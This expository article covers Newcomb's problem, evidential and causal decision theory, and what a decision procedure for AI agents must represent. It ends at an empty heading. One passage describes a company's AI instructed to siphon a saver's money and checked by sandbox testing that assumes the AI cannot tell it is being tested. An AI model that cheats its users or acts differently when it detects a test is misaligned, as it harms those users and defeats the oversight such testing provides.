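# Newcomb's problem and the search for a consistent decision procedure for AI agents

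## Newcomb's problem and the two standard decision rules

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose among actions when it is unsure of their consequences. An agent must choose between two actions after a reliable predictor has forecast the choice and set the payoffs based on that forecast. Two principles of choice that agree in almost every other case give opposite answers here, and there is still no consensus after more than fifty years of debate.

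Newcomb's problem describes a situation that is exotic for a person but fairly ordinary for a computer program, since anyone who holds a copy of the program can run it ahead of time and see what it does. The puzzle has therefore drawn new interest in artificial intelligence research. A decision procedure is an algorithm that takes a description of a situation and returns an action. Researchers do not yet know whether any such procedure lets a program reason about its own code, its options and other agents' knowledge of that code without contradicting itself or giving up payoffs it could have had.

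### The problem and its history

A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The chooser may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor (called Omega in many sources) examined the chooser and forecast the choice. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The contents can no longer change. The chooser knows all of this, including how accurate the predictor is, but not the forecast.

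The physicist William Newcomb, of the Livermore laboratory in California, devised the problem in 1960. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard it in 1963 from the physicist Martin Kruskal, a friend of Newcomb's, and published the first analysis in 1969. Martin Gardner introduced it to a general audience in his July 1973 *Scientific American* column, and so many readers wrote in that he asked Nozick to go through the letters. Gardner printed the results in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (March 1974). Of the first 148 readers who tried to resolve the paradox, 89 would take one box and 37 would take both. Another 13 thought the conditions were impossible or inconsistent, five recommended some form of cheating, and four held that such a predictor could not exist.

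Short accounts of Newcomb's problem leave out much about the predictor, and some disagreements come from filling the gaps differently. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) lists the conditions that most writers would accept. The predictor is part of the physical world and does not see the future. The chooser has ample time to think after the predictor has closed the boxes, because earlier thinking might influence the forecast. The chooser cares only about money, in proportion to its amount, and plays only once.

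The condition on accuracy needs more care. Write p for the predictor's accuracy. Then

P(forecast of one box | chooser takes one) = P(forecast of two boxes | chooser takes two) = p.

This measures the predictor's skill with each kind of chooser, not the overall share of correct forecasts. If 99 percent of people take both boxes, a predictor who always forecasts two-boxing is right 99 percent of the time but has no skill. Neal also requires that p be the chooser's own probability that the forecast is correct, whichever act they suppose they will take, and that nothing else they know should change it. For example, remembering a good argument for taking both boxes, or feeling initially inclined to take only one, gives them no reason to think the predictor is less likely to forecast their choice correctly.

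### Dominance against expected utility

The four possible outcomes are these:

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for taking both boxes compares the rows one column at a time. The million is either there or not, and the choice cannot change that. In both columns, taking both boxes (the lower row) yields $1,000 more. One action *dominates* another if it does better in every possible state of the world, and under the dominance principle the chooser should never take a dominated action.

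The argument for taking one box is based on the predictor's reliability. Someone who takes both boxes will almost certainly leave with $1,000, because the predictor will have foreseen the choice, while someone who takes one will almost certainly leave with $1,000,000. One-boxing therefore has a much higher expected payoff when each outcome is weighted by its probability given the act.

Dominance depends on how the possibilities are divided. Nozick's discussion in Gardner's column includes a second table with the same four payoffs, but its columns are "the forecast is correct" and "the forecast is incorrect". One-boxing then pays $1,000,000 or $0, two-boxing pays $1,000 or $1,001,000, and neither row dominates.

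Some restriction on the columns is necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates this with a student who does not study because they reason that studying is wasted effort whether they are going to pass or fail. The mistake is to treat passing and failing as independent of studying. According to the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the two standard decision theories differ in whether they require states to be *probabilistically* or *causally* independent of the acts. Either requirement exposes the student's error. In Newcomb's problem, the contents of the opaque box are causally independent of the act but not probabilistically independent of it.

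### The two rules

Both theories tell an agent to maximise expected utility. The utility U(o) of an outcome o is a number that measures how much the agent values it (here, dollars). The expected utility of an act a is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability if the agent does a:

EU(a) = Σ P(o if a) · U(o), summed over the possible outcomes o.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses this common form to show that the two rules differ only in how to read the word "if".

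Evidential decision theory (EDT) reads it as conditional probability. The probability of o conditional on a is

P(o | a) = P(o and a) / P(a), defined only when P(a) is above zero.

This is the probability that the agent would give to o on learning that it had done a. EDT is the rule of choosing the act with the highest expected utility conditional on its being chosen. Where x stands for what the agent has observed and V for the utility it ends up with,

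EDT: choose the a that maximises E[V | Obs = x, Act = a].

Causal decision theory (CDT) reads "if" as a causal intervention. The usual formal version comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who represents a situation as a graph with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. To intervene on an act, one finds the node that stands for it, cuts the arrows that lead into it, sets the node to the value a, and recomputes whatever lies downstream. Everything else keeps the probability it had before. Pearl writes this operation as do(Act = a), and CDT becomes

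CDT: choose the a that maximises E[V | Obs = x, do(Act = a)].

In Yudkowsky and Soares's graph of Newcomb's problem, the agent's predisposition causes both the act and the prediction. The prediction determines what is in the opaque box, and the act and the box's contents together determine the payoff. Conditioning on the act changes the probabilities assigned to the predisposition, and therefore to the contents of the box. Intervening on the act removes the arrow from predisposition to act, so those probabilities stay the same.

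CDT predates Pearl's graphs. In a 1972 letter to David Lewis, Robert Stalnaker suggested weighting outcomes by the probability of a conditional such as "if I took one box, the forecast would have been one-boxing". Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the idea in print in 1978. Lewis gave another version in 1981, which averages over hypotheses about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on its acts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these versions agree in any case that meets their background assumptions, and they all favour taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

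### Working the numbers

Under EDT the chance that the opaque box is full is p for someone who takes one box and 1 − p for someone who takes two. So

- one box: 1,000,000p
- both boxes: 1,001,000(1 − p) + 1,000p = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p

One-boxing has the higher expected value when 2,000,000p exceeds 1,001,000, that is, when p exceeds 0.5005. At exactly that value, each option is worth $500,500. At 95 percent accuracy, one-boxing is worth $950,000 and two-boxing $51,000.

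*Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis 1979) gives the general threshold. The two theories conflict once the predictor's reliability exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the small prize divided by the value of the large one. Lewis averaged the reliability over the two acts, so it need not be the same for both. When the small prize is worth far less than the large one, a predictor barely better than a coin toss is enough to produce the conflict, so rejecting the idea of a near-infallible predictor does not remove it.

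For CDT the relevant number is the chooser's credence q, meaning their degree of belief, that the opaque box is full. An intervention on the act leaves q alone:

- one box: 1,000,000q
- both boxes: 1,000,000q + 1,000

The difference is $1,000 whatever q is, so the argument doesn't require the chooser to be optimistic about the box. If the predictor is 99 percent accurate, a chooser who is sure of taking both boxes should set q at 0.01, which makes taking one box worth $10,000 and taking both worth $11,000. A chooser who is sure of taking one box should set q at 0.99, which makes the values $990,000 and $991,000. Beliefs about one's own choice change both values by the same amount. Nozick made the related point that proponents of the dominance argument expect to leave with only $1,000 and still think it best to take both boxes, so they are not trying to outwit the predictor, as some readers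 had thought.

### A program in place of the person

Newcomb's problem leaves open how the predictor makes its prediction. Lewis thought the best example of a predictive process was simulation, in which the predictor builds a replica of the chooser, puts it in a replica of the situation, and watches what it does. Lewis wrote that the replica could be made of flesh or could be "a pattern of bits in a computer".

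If the chooser is a program, the predictor can use a copy of it as the replica. Suppose the program is deterministic, so that the same input always yields the same output. The predictor gives the copy the description of the two boxes, reads its answer and fills the opaque box accordingly. Later the program receives the same description and returns the same answer. The accuracy p is therefore 1, and the predictor needs no brain scan or theory of psychology. Only two cells of the payoff table can occur, the $1,000,000 for taking one box and the $1,000 for taking both. CDT still uses all four cells, because its intervention changes the output of the later run while holding the output of the earlier run fixed.

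*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) lists things one can do to an AI agent that one cannot easily do to a person, such as running several copies of it, erasing its memory and inspecting its source code. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) gives a commercial example, in which a saver considers letting a company's AI manage $100,000. If the AI cooperates, the parties split a profit of $50,000. But the company may have instructed it to siphon off the whole $150,000, and with no way to check, the saver declines. If the saver can pay $7,000 to run the AI in a sandbox first, and so act as the predictor, there is a new equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing its own strategy alone). In this equilibrium, the saver runs the test five times in six and the company cheats only 7 percent of the time.

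Kovařík and colleagues assume that the AI either does not learn that it is in a test or cannot react to this. That assumption complicates Newcomb's problem, because a program that cannot tell the predictor's run from the real one has to allow that its current output may determine whether the box is filled. Suppose it gives probability s to being in the predictor's run, and cares about the money that the real run will collect. By purely causal reasoning, one-boxing then gains $1,000,000 with probability s and loses $1,000 with probability 1 − s, so it is the better choice once s exceeds 1 in 1,001. For this reason, Neal argues that CDT favours one-boxing when the predictor works by simulating thought. The theories conflict again if the program can tell that it is the later run, or if the predictor works out the answer by analysing the code without running it.

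### Two copies of one program

The predictor can drop out altogether. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players separately choose to cooperate or defect, and each does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the twin version the two players reason identically. Let them be two copies of one deterministic program, running in separate rooms with the same input and no communication. With the dollar amounts that Yudkowsky and Soares use, each copy faces these payoffs:

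| | Other copy cooperates | Other copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

This is Newcomb's table with cooperating in place of one-boxing and the other copy's move in place of the forecast. Lewis concluded that the Prisoner's Dilemma is a Newcomb problem, or two of them, one per prisoner. The lack of an advance forecast makes no difference, because the problem requires only a process that tracks the choice without being caused by it.

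Under EDT, each copy compares $1,000,000 for cooperating with $1,000 for defecting, and cooperates. Under CDT, each assigns some credence q that the other will cooperate, compares 1,000,000q for cooperating with 1,000,000q + 1,000 for defecting, and defects, so each collects $1,000. The size of the prizes does not affect the causal comparison. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) uses payoffs of 2 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. The causal values are 2q for cooperating and 2q + 1 for defecting, so CDT still recommends defecting.

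### What such a program has to represent

A person can leave much of this to intuition, but a programmer has to write it down. The two cases above show three things the program's model of the world must contain.

An AI agent's own code is part of the world it reasons about, and so are its copies. Self-description is possible in principle. Yudkowsky and Soares point to a theorem, which Stephen Kleene proved in 1938, that shows how to construct a program that contains and manipulates an accurate description of itself. Fitting that description into a decision rule is harder. Pearl's graphs treat the act as a single node, but in a real machine many transistors produce the act. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of an agent that might overheat, where some actions take more computation than others. A model that leaves out the transistors may miss this difference.

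The program also has to assign values to the actions it does not take, since it must compare them to call one best. A deterministic program in a deterministic environment will return exactly one action. If it knows itself well enough to give the others probability zero, EDT's probabilities conditional on those actions are undefined. Adding a little randomness does not fully solve this. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that will take the better of two actions only if cosmic rays hit it. Conditional on taking that action, the agent has been damaged, so the better action may look worse because of the damage. CDT avoids the undefined probabilities, but it needs a graph that specifies what to hold fixed when the action changes. For two copies of one program, holding the other copy fixed means supposing that the same computation gave two different answers on the same input.

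Finally, the program must represent what others know of its code, even when that knowledge is partial. *An introduction to Newcomblike problems* calls a situation Newcomblike if another agent knows something about the chooser's decision algorithm, even if that agent could not simulate it. Soares and Fallenstein's example is a system in a Prisoner's Dilemma with its own programmers, who can predict with 90 percent accuracy whether it will cooperate. If the programmers cooperate exactly when they expect cooperation, then with the small payoffs above, EDT values cooperating at 1.8 and defecting at 1.2, while CDT still values defecting at 1 more than cooperating. The program can compute the EDT values only if it has a model in which the programmers' move depends on what they know about its code.

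## Why the problem is still open, and what a designer needs from an answer

Philosophers still disagree about Newcomb's problem. In 2020 the research index PhilPapers surveyed 1,785 of them, and 1,071 knew the problem well enough to say how they would answer it. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 31 percent accepted or leaned towards one-boxing, 39 percent accepted or leaned towards two-boxing, and 31 percent gave another answer (a few gave more than one). Decision theorists lean much further towards two-boxing. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, an analysis of the same data, reports that 73 percent of 48 decision theorists favoured two-boxing and 21 percent favoured one-boxing.

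Other groups lean toward taking one box. Neal describes a 1992 experiment in which Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people that an MIT program with a good record had predicted their choice. The program did not exist. About 65 percent of the participants took one box. Nozick had found in 1969 that his friends and students split almost evenly and that each half thought the other was "just being silly", as quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Newcomb's Problem*.

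Recent papers disagree as well. Neal argued in August 2026 for taking both boxes against any predictor that someone could build today. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the most successful agent to take only one box. In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger (2023) argues that EDT itself often recommends two-boxing once the agent has thought long enough. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) derives a condition under which either choice can be the better one.

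### "Why ain'cha rich?"

The best-known argument for one-boxing is a taunt: if two-boxers are so smart, why aren't they rich? Its premises are roughly these:

1. One-boxers end up richer on average. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, they average $990,000 and two-boxers average $11,000.
2. The chooser has no reason to expect to be an exception.
3. Everyone in the problem faces the same choice and wants only money.
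4. If people with the same aim face the same choice, the rational act is the one that predictably leaves those who take it better off.

Two-boxers usually grant the first two premises and object to the third. Someone with a full opaque box is choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, while someone with an empty one is choosing between nothing and $1,000. In either case, one-boxing yields $1,000 less than two-boxing. Most one-boxers faced the first choice and most two-boxers faced the second. On this view, the predictor gives better options to people it expects to choose irrationally, so their wealth is no evidence that they chose well.

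Nozick made the same point by imagining a friend who stands behind the boxes and can see inside the opaque one. The friend isn't allowed to speak, but the chooser knows that the friend would advise taking both boxes whether or not the million is there.

Causal decision theorists may agree, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that a person who expects to meet the predictor should cultivate a disposition to one-box beforehand. They maintain only that one-boxing is irrational once the boxes are closed. This doesn't change the advice for a person already in front of the boxes, but it matters to the designer of an AI agent, who chooses the agent's disposition.

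### The smoking lesion and the tickle defence

EDT also seems to give bad advice in some cases. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes cancer and also makes people more likely to smoke. Smokers therefore get cancer more often, even though smoking does not cause it. Susan would enjoy smoking but cares much more about avoiding cancer. Almost everyone agrees that she should smoke, because abstaining will not remove a lesion. CDT also recommends smoking, but EDT seems to recommend abstaining, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion.

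Altair (2013), in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, works through a version with a parasite, because readers find it hard to forget that smoking really does cause cancer. In the example, infection makes people fonder of cats and also makes certain symptoms more likely. Let s be the pleasure of adoring cats and B the harm from the symptoms. Under EDT,

- adore cats: s − P(symptoms | adore) · B
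- do not: −P(symptoms | do not adore) · B

so EDT recommends adoring cats only if s/B exceeds P(symptoms | adore) − P(symptoms | do not adore). If the symptoms are 100 times as bad as the cats are pleasant, EDT advises against cats as soon as cat lovers run a risk more than one percentage point higher than other people's. CDT uses the same probability of symptoms in both lines, so it recommends the cats whenever s is above zero.

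Defenders of EDT have a reply called the tickle defence. If the lesion makes people smoke by making them want to, Susan can notice the desire (the "tickle") before she decides. The desire already tells her that she probably has the lesion, and smoking adds no further bad news:

P(cancer | smoke and tickle) = P(cancer | tickle).

EDT then recommends smoking. Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey extended the idea to Newcomb's problem. A rational agent's choice comes from its beliefs and desires, so whatever the predictor detected must have affected the choice through them. An agent that already knows its own beliefs and desires learns nothing more about the prediction from its choice, so EDT recommends taking both boxes.

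It is less clear that deliberation leads the agent to two-box. Huttegger sets out an objection from Brian Skyrms, who modelled deliberation as a process in which the agent's probability of choosing an option rises while that option has the higher evidential value. Following the tickle defence, Skyrms let the gap between P(full | one box) and P(full | both boxes) shrink to zero as the agent becomes sure of what it will do. An undecided agent starts with a wide gap, so one-boxing has the higher evidential value. The agent moves towards one-boxing, and the gap narrows as it does. When the gap reaches 0.001, the evidence from one-boxing adds only $1,000 in expected value, the same as the transparent box, and deliberation stops with the agent leaning strongly towards one box. Only an agent that starts out nearly certain of two-boxing ends up two-boxing.

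Huttegger changes one assumption of the model and finds plausible forms of deliberation that do lead to two-boxing. Conflict with CDT remains when the agent expects not to be fully effective in its own decision-making. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that the two theories may disagree if the predictor knows more about how the agent decides than the agent does. This exception is serious for a program because its makers may well have studied its code more closely than it can.

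### From the lesion to the boxes

Neal's case for two-boxing starts from the smoking lesion problem and modifies it step by step. Ahmed had pointed out that if Susan can feel the tickle, she is not in a real smoking lesion problem, because EDT and CDT then agree. So Neal removes the tickle. He supposes that everyone wants to smoke, everyone knows the facts, and the lesion works by influencing which decision rule people use. People with the lesion tend to reason causally, and therefore smoke. Wanting to smoke is no longer evidence of having the lesion, and EDT now recommends abstaining.

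Neal thinks smoking is still right, because if you noticed that the people you consider rational get cancer more often than others, you would hardly try to avoid cancer by acting irrationally. Neal also considers a test that reveals whether the agent has the lesion. EDT recommends paying a small sum for the result and then smoking regardless of what it shows, which seems like a waste of money. Ahmed has answered a similar argument about Newcomb's problem. Applied here, the answer is that the agent faces different problems before and after the test, because smoking is evidence of the lesion only beforehand, and that treating this difference as irrelevant assumes that EDT is wrong.

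The next case is an "impersonal" Newcomb problem. The predictor makes one prediction for the whole population and fills everyone's opaque box if most people would one-box. Choosers know that the share of one-boxers is either R or 1 − R, with R above one half, and find both equally likely. A chooser who feels typical treats their own choice as a sample of one:

P(full | one box) = 0.5R / (0.5R + 0.5(1 − R)) = R.

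If R is 0.8, EDT recommends one-boxing by a wide margin. But everyone's opaque box has the same contents, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers. The "Why ain'cha rich?" argument therefore gives no reason to one-box here, even though two-boxers still expect to be poor and one-boxers still expect to be rich.

A similar predictor could, without exotic technology, sort people into categories, such as whether they have taken a philosophy course, and know how often each category one-boxes. In one of Neal's examples, 80 percent of people belong to a group in which 5 percent one-box, and the rest belong to a group in which 55 percent do. With some randomisation, the predictor can be right 77 percent of the time about one-boxers and two-boxers alike, far above the 50.05 percent threshold beyond which EDT and CDT recommend different choices. Neal says that the correlation again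 comes from common causes that the chooser can't affect, so the chooser should take both boxes.

The argument depends on the step where the lesion affects the decision rule. Neal admits that the judgement there is intuitive and that a supporter of EDT might abstain from smoking. The argument also concerns people whom a predictor knows only through statistics about others. Neal leaves open whether the answer carries over to an AI that the predictor can copy exactly.

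### XOR blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein give a case against EDT that they believe the tickle defence cannot handle. They call it evidential blackmail, though it is better known as XOR blackmail. An AI that trades stocks has heard rumours about the head of a company it has invested in, and it thinks there is a 0.4 percent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who has the AI's source code, and can predict it perfectly, finds out whether there is a scandal. If there is a scandal or the AI would pay on receiving the message, but not both, the researcher sends the AI a message that asks for $100 million and explains all of this.

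Once the message arrives, an EDT agent pays. It reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, while if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. A CDT agent refuses, because paying has no effect on whether the scandal happened.

The cost of EDT's answer is easier to see if we calculate the expected losses before any message arrives. An AI that would pay receives the message whenever there is no scandal, which is 99.6 percent of the time, so its expected loss is 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = $100.2 million. An AI that would refuse receives the message only when there is a scandal, so its expected loss is 0.004 × 150 = $0.6 million.

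This is also a problem for the "why ain'cha rich?" argument. Agents that pay lose less than those that refuse if we count only agents that receive the message, but those that refuse do far better if we count all agents that might receive it. The argument therefore can't settle whether to pay until someone specifies which group to compare.

### Death in Damascus and the money-losing bets

CDT's difficulties are not limited to Newcomb's problem, where one act is at least better whatever the predictor did. Gibbard and Harper discussed a case in which neither act dominates. A man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. Death will go to whichever city a very reliable forecast gives for the man, who can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Suppose survival is worth 1,000, the journey costs 1, and the forecast is right 99 percent of the time. If q is the man's credence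 that Death will go to Aleppo, the causal values are

- stay: 1,000q
- flee: 1,000(1 − q) − 1

If the man is sure he will stay, q is 0.01, so staying is worth 10 and fleeing 989, and under CDT he should flee. If he is sure he will flee, q is 0.99, so staying is worth 990 and fleeing 9, and he should stay. Whichever option he settles on, CDT favors the other. Under EDT, staying is worth 10 and fleeing 9, so he should stay and save the fare.

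One response is that the man has not finished deliberating. Huttegger describes a proposal from James Joyce, building on Skyrms, that a fully rational decision must come from beliefs that reflect all the available information, including what one's own inclinations reveal. Here deliberation can settle where q is 0.4995 and both options are worth 499.5, so CDT permits either. The man now gives himself about an even chance of survival, though if the forecast also covers how he breaks ties, his real chance is 1 in 100. Since he will almost certainly die in either city, CDT can cost him at most the fare.

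Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer devised a game in which the same kind of instability costs money. A seller offers two sealed boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. The seller has already put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would *not* buy, and her predictions are right 75 percent of the time. She never predicts that the buyer will take both, so at least one box contains money. The buyer's credences that each box is full must therefore add up to at least 1, which means at least one of them must be 0.5 or more. CDT gives that box an expected profit of at least $3 × 0.5 − $1 = $0.50 and recommends buying. But the box the buyer picks contains money only a quarter of the time, so the buyer loses 25 cents on average. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) lists a money pump of this kind among CDT's weaknesses.

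More deliberation doesn't help, because CDT always values at least one box above its price. If the buyer becomes confident that it will decline, each box probably contains $3 and buying looks even better. Oesterheld and Conitzer also let the buyer pay 20 cents the day before to avoid receiving the offer. A CDT agent that foresees its own purchase expects to lose 25 cents on it, so it pays the 20 cents. That is a certain loss, and the agent could have avoided it by declining both offers.

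A related objection is Ahmed's Newcomb insurance, in which the agent chooses its boxes and then bets on whether the prediction was right. Suppose the small prize is $40 and the predictor is right slightly more than 75 percent of the time. The agent can risk $75 to win $25 by betting that the prediction was right, or risk $25 to win $75 by betting that it was wrong. A CDT agent takes both boxes and then bets that the prediction was right, since that bet has the higher expected payoff. Taking one box and betting that the prediction was wrong would have paid $10 more whatever the prediction was. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* has a version based on the smoking lesion in which a CDT agent is sure to lose 50 cents.

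Causal theorists have a standard answer to objections based on sequences of choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, many hold that we should judge the rationality of each choice at the time the agent makes it, because the agent never controls the whole sequence at once. A sequence is then rational if every choice in it is. Neal adds that nobody could set up Newcomb insurance without simulating the chooser's thoughts, and that CDT reaches a sensible decision there once the instability is resolved.

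The basic two-box sale is harder to answer this way, because it involves only one choice. A causal theorist can still say that the seller, like Newcomb's predictor, has arranged for good choices to do worse than bad ones. But the two-boxer facing an empty box could not have gotten the million, whereas the buyer could have avoided any loss by declining.

### What it means to perform well

Sjölander complains that decision theorists often announce which theory gets a case right without saying how they measure success. Joyce has said that CDT gets Newcomb's problem right, and Levinstein and Soares have said that EDT does. To supply a measure, Sjölander imagines a policymaker who can determine which decision theory a whole population follows, perhaps through education, and wants to maximize average utility. A theory d's score is E(U(d)), the expected utility if everyone followed d.

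Sjölander proposes a third rule, *personal decision theory*. On his definitions, CDT and EDT both use averages over a population, whereas under the personal rule each agent chooses the act that would give it the highest utility, as far as it can judge. Suppose 60 percent of people would be better off smoking and 40 percent would be better off not smoking. Under CDT everyone smokes and 60 percent get their better outcome, while under the personal rule everyone gets theirs. Sjölander proves that the personal rule scores at least as well as any other, and CDT at least as well as EDT, under two assumptions. Agents must have correct beliefs about the quantities their rule uses, and the theory they follow must affect their utility only through the act it leads them to take.

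Newcomb's problem can violate the second assumption, because the predictor may detect the theory itself and fill the box accordingly. The personal rule takes both boxes and does no better than CDT. Let Δ be the amount by which the probability of a two-boxing forecast rises if the population follows CDT instead of EDT. Then

E(U(CDT)) − E(U(EDT)) = $1,000 − $1,000,000Δ,

so CDT does better only if Δ is below 0.001. This explains a good deal of the disagreement. If the predictor looks only at age and education, a change of decision theory leaves the forecast as it was, Δ is 0, and two-boxing wins. If the predictor runs a copy of the chooser's program, Δ is 1 and one-boxing wins by $999,000. Neal and Yudkowsky and Soares are to some extent describing different predictors.

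A two-boxer can reject the measure because it ranks theories that someone might instil in advance and does not determine which act is rational once the boxes are closed. The objection reflects two conceptions of what a decision theory is for. One treats it as a theory of advice, which identifies the best act at a single decision point, given the agent's beliefs, preferences and available acts at that moment. The other treats it as a theory of design, in which a decision problem is a function that takes a whole decision *procedure* as input and returns an outcome. The function may involve randomness, and it may call the procedure several times, including on situations that never arise.

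Newcomb's problem is easy to write as a function that calls the decision procedure twice, first to determine whether to fill the opaque box and then to make the choice. Both calls return the same answer, so only two of the four outcomes in the payoff table can occur, and the opaque box is always empty for a procedure that takes both boxes.

The design view needs rules about which problems count, and fairness is an obvious one. A problem is fair if its payoffs depend on what the agent does or would do, not on how it reasons. If a predictor gives a million dollars to every agent whose source code contains the word "evidential", a designer learns nothing about the quality of EDT from the result. A fair problem may run the agent's decision procedure but may not read its code. Newcomb's problem passes this test, since the predictor would reward one-boxing even if the agent chose it through muddled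 reasoning. Sjölander needs a similar condition to compare the theories at all, and assumes that two theories which always recommend the same act lead to the same forecasts. The contentious part of the definition is "would do". If only the act itself may affect the payoff, Newcomb's problem is unfair, and the complaint that it rewards irrationality has some basis.

A problem is *calibrated* for a procedure if the probabilities the procedure is given to believe match the frequencies that result from running it in that problem. The smoking lesion is not calibrated for CDT. If everyone follows CDT and wants to smoke, everyone smokes, with or without the lesion, so smoking is no evidence about cancer. Sjölander notes the same thing about his own model, in which the lesion can influence who smokes only if some agents in the population follow neither EDT nor CDT. A CDT agent that believes the statistics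 apply to its own choice has false beliefs about itself, and it seems odd to judge a procedure by how it handles a problem it could never be in.

Lewis rejected any such requirement. The tickle defence assumes that agents know their own beliefs and desires and choose on the basis of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Lewis objected that some agents lack this self-knowledge or don't choose in this way, and that a decision theory should still identify the rational choice for them. This is hard to dispute as a point about advice, since confused people need advice too. A designer has less reason to accept it, because nobody would deliberately give a machine false beliefs about itself. But a machine can acquire them without anyone intending it, so calibration is an idealisation, and a full theory would also have to explain how an agent comes to have accurate beliefs about its own behaviour.

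### Why a designer needs an answer

Soares and Fallenstein write explicitly from the designer's point of view. They are concerned with systems that may become more capable than people, where one bad decision at a critical moment could be catastrophic. They argue that testing isn't enough for such systems, because a system may later meet situations its programmers never imagined. Their example is a genetic algorithm that Jon Bird and Paul Layzell ran in 2002 to evolve an oscillating circuit. In a simulation the algorithm would have produced an oscillator, but on real hardware it turned the motherboard's circuit tracks into a makeshift radio that picked up oscillating signals from nearby computers.

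Soares and Fallenstein say that designers need to understand why an algorithm should make good decisions before they can be confident about its behaviour outside the tests. They ask for a precise definition of the best decision. They want a procedure that takes a description of an environment and of an agent within it, and returns the best action available to that agent. The procedure may be far too slow to run, because its purpose is to specify what practical shortcuts should approximate. People who can't specify this are probably not ready to design the shortcuts. The obvious definition, which is to list the actions, work out what would happen under each, and choose the best, is incomplete because CDT and EDT disagree about what would happen.

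Soares and Fallenstein's *counterfactual blackmail* suggests that if a designer picks either theory and accepts a few losses in strange cases, other people could create those cases deliberately. A researcher obtains the source code of a wealthy trading AI and can predict its behaviour perfectly. The researcher has built a virus that would crash the market, costing the researcher and the AI at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus stays inactive for a day, and the AI can stop it only by sending the researcher $100 million. The researcher is very risk-averse and will release the virus only if quite sure that the AI will pay.

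Once the virus is out, CDT and EDT both take its release as given and compare a loss of $100 million with a loss of at least $150 million, so both pay. The researcher can work this out from the code, and so releases the virus and collects the money. If the AI were certain to refuse, the researcher would never release the virus and the AI would lose nothing.

The predictor does not have to be perfect for this to matter. Suppose the researcher has probability e of misjudging an AI that would refuse and releasing the virus anyway, which costs the AI $150 million. Refusing then costs $150 million × e on average, while always paying costs $100 million, so refusing is the better policy as long as e is below two thirds.

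## Options for an agent that can prove what it will do

A blackmailer who has an agent's code can work out what the agent will do, and in principle the agent can too. If the agent's program is deterministic, only one action is consistent with its code. Once the agent has proved which action that is, supposing that it does anything else contradicts something it knows.

Under material implication, the standard reading of "if P then Q" in logic, the sentence is false only when P is true and Q is false, so it is true whenever P is false. Suppose a program will take a $5 bill and leave a $10 bill. Then "if it takes the $10 bill, it gets $10" and "if it takes the $10 bill, it gets nothing" are both true.

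Soares and Fallenstein explain why material implication is still tempting. The environment can be a program, U(), that contains the agent, A(), and any copies or predictors of it. A proof that "A() = a" implies "U() = u" has to account for all of them. The designer then needs no separate method for finding the agent's copies, because the agent can search for proofs instead.

### Quining and Löb's theorem

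A formal proof is a list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so a program can check it. Most of these agents use Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the natural numbers. Numbers can encode programs and proofs, so PA can express sentences such as "program A returns 5" and "PA proves P". The usual abbreviation for "PA proves P" is □P.

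The agent also has to refer to its own source code, which Kleene's theorem shows is possible. The usual technique is *quining*, in which the programmer writes a text with a gap and an instruction to fill the gap with a quotation of that text. Following the instruction produces the program's complete source. A similar construction in arithmetic produces sentences that refer to themselves.

Löb's theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* dates to 1953, is about sentences of the form "if P is provable, then P is true":

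If PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.

Löb's theorem shows that PA proves □P → P only if it also proves P, even though □P → P means only that P is true if PA proves it. For instance, if P is "0 = 1", then □P → P amounts to the claim that PA is consistent. So if PA proved its own consistency, it would also prove that 0 = 1.

The proof uses three facts. If PA proves P, it also proves □P. PA also proves □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q) and □P → □□P. Arbital's *Provability logic* gives the first two as basic principles of GL, the logic of how □ behaves. Now assume that PA proves □P → P.

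1. Construct a self-referring sentence S that is provably equivalent to □S → P.
2. If PA proves S, then it proves □S → P. It also proves □S, so it proves P. PA can carry out this argument itself, and therefore proves □S → □P.
3. Combining this with the assumption, PA proves □S → P.
4. That is equivalent to S, so PA proves S, and therefore □S.
5. From □S and □S → P, PA proves P.

The theorem has useful applications, such as letting programs that read each other's code prove that they will cooperate. But Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) describe it in *Understanding Trust* as a serious obstacle to showing that logical agents would keep their properties over time.

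### The five-and-ten problem

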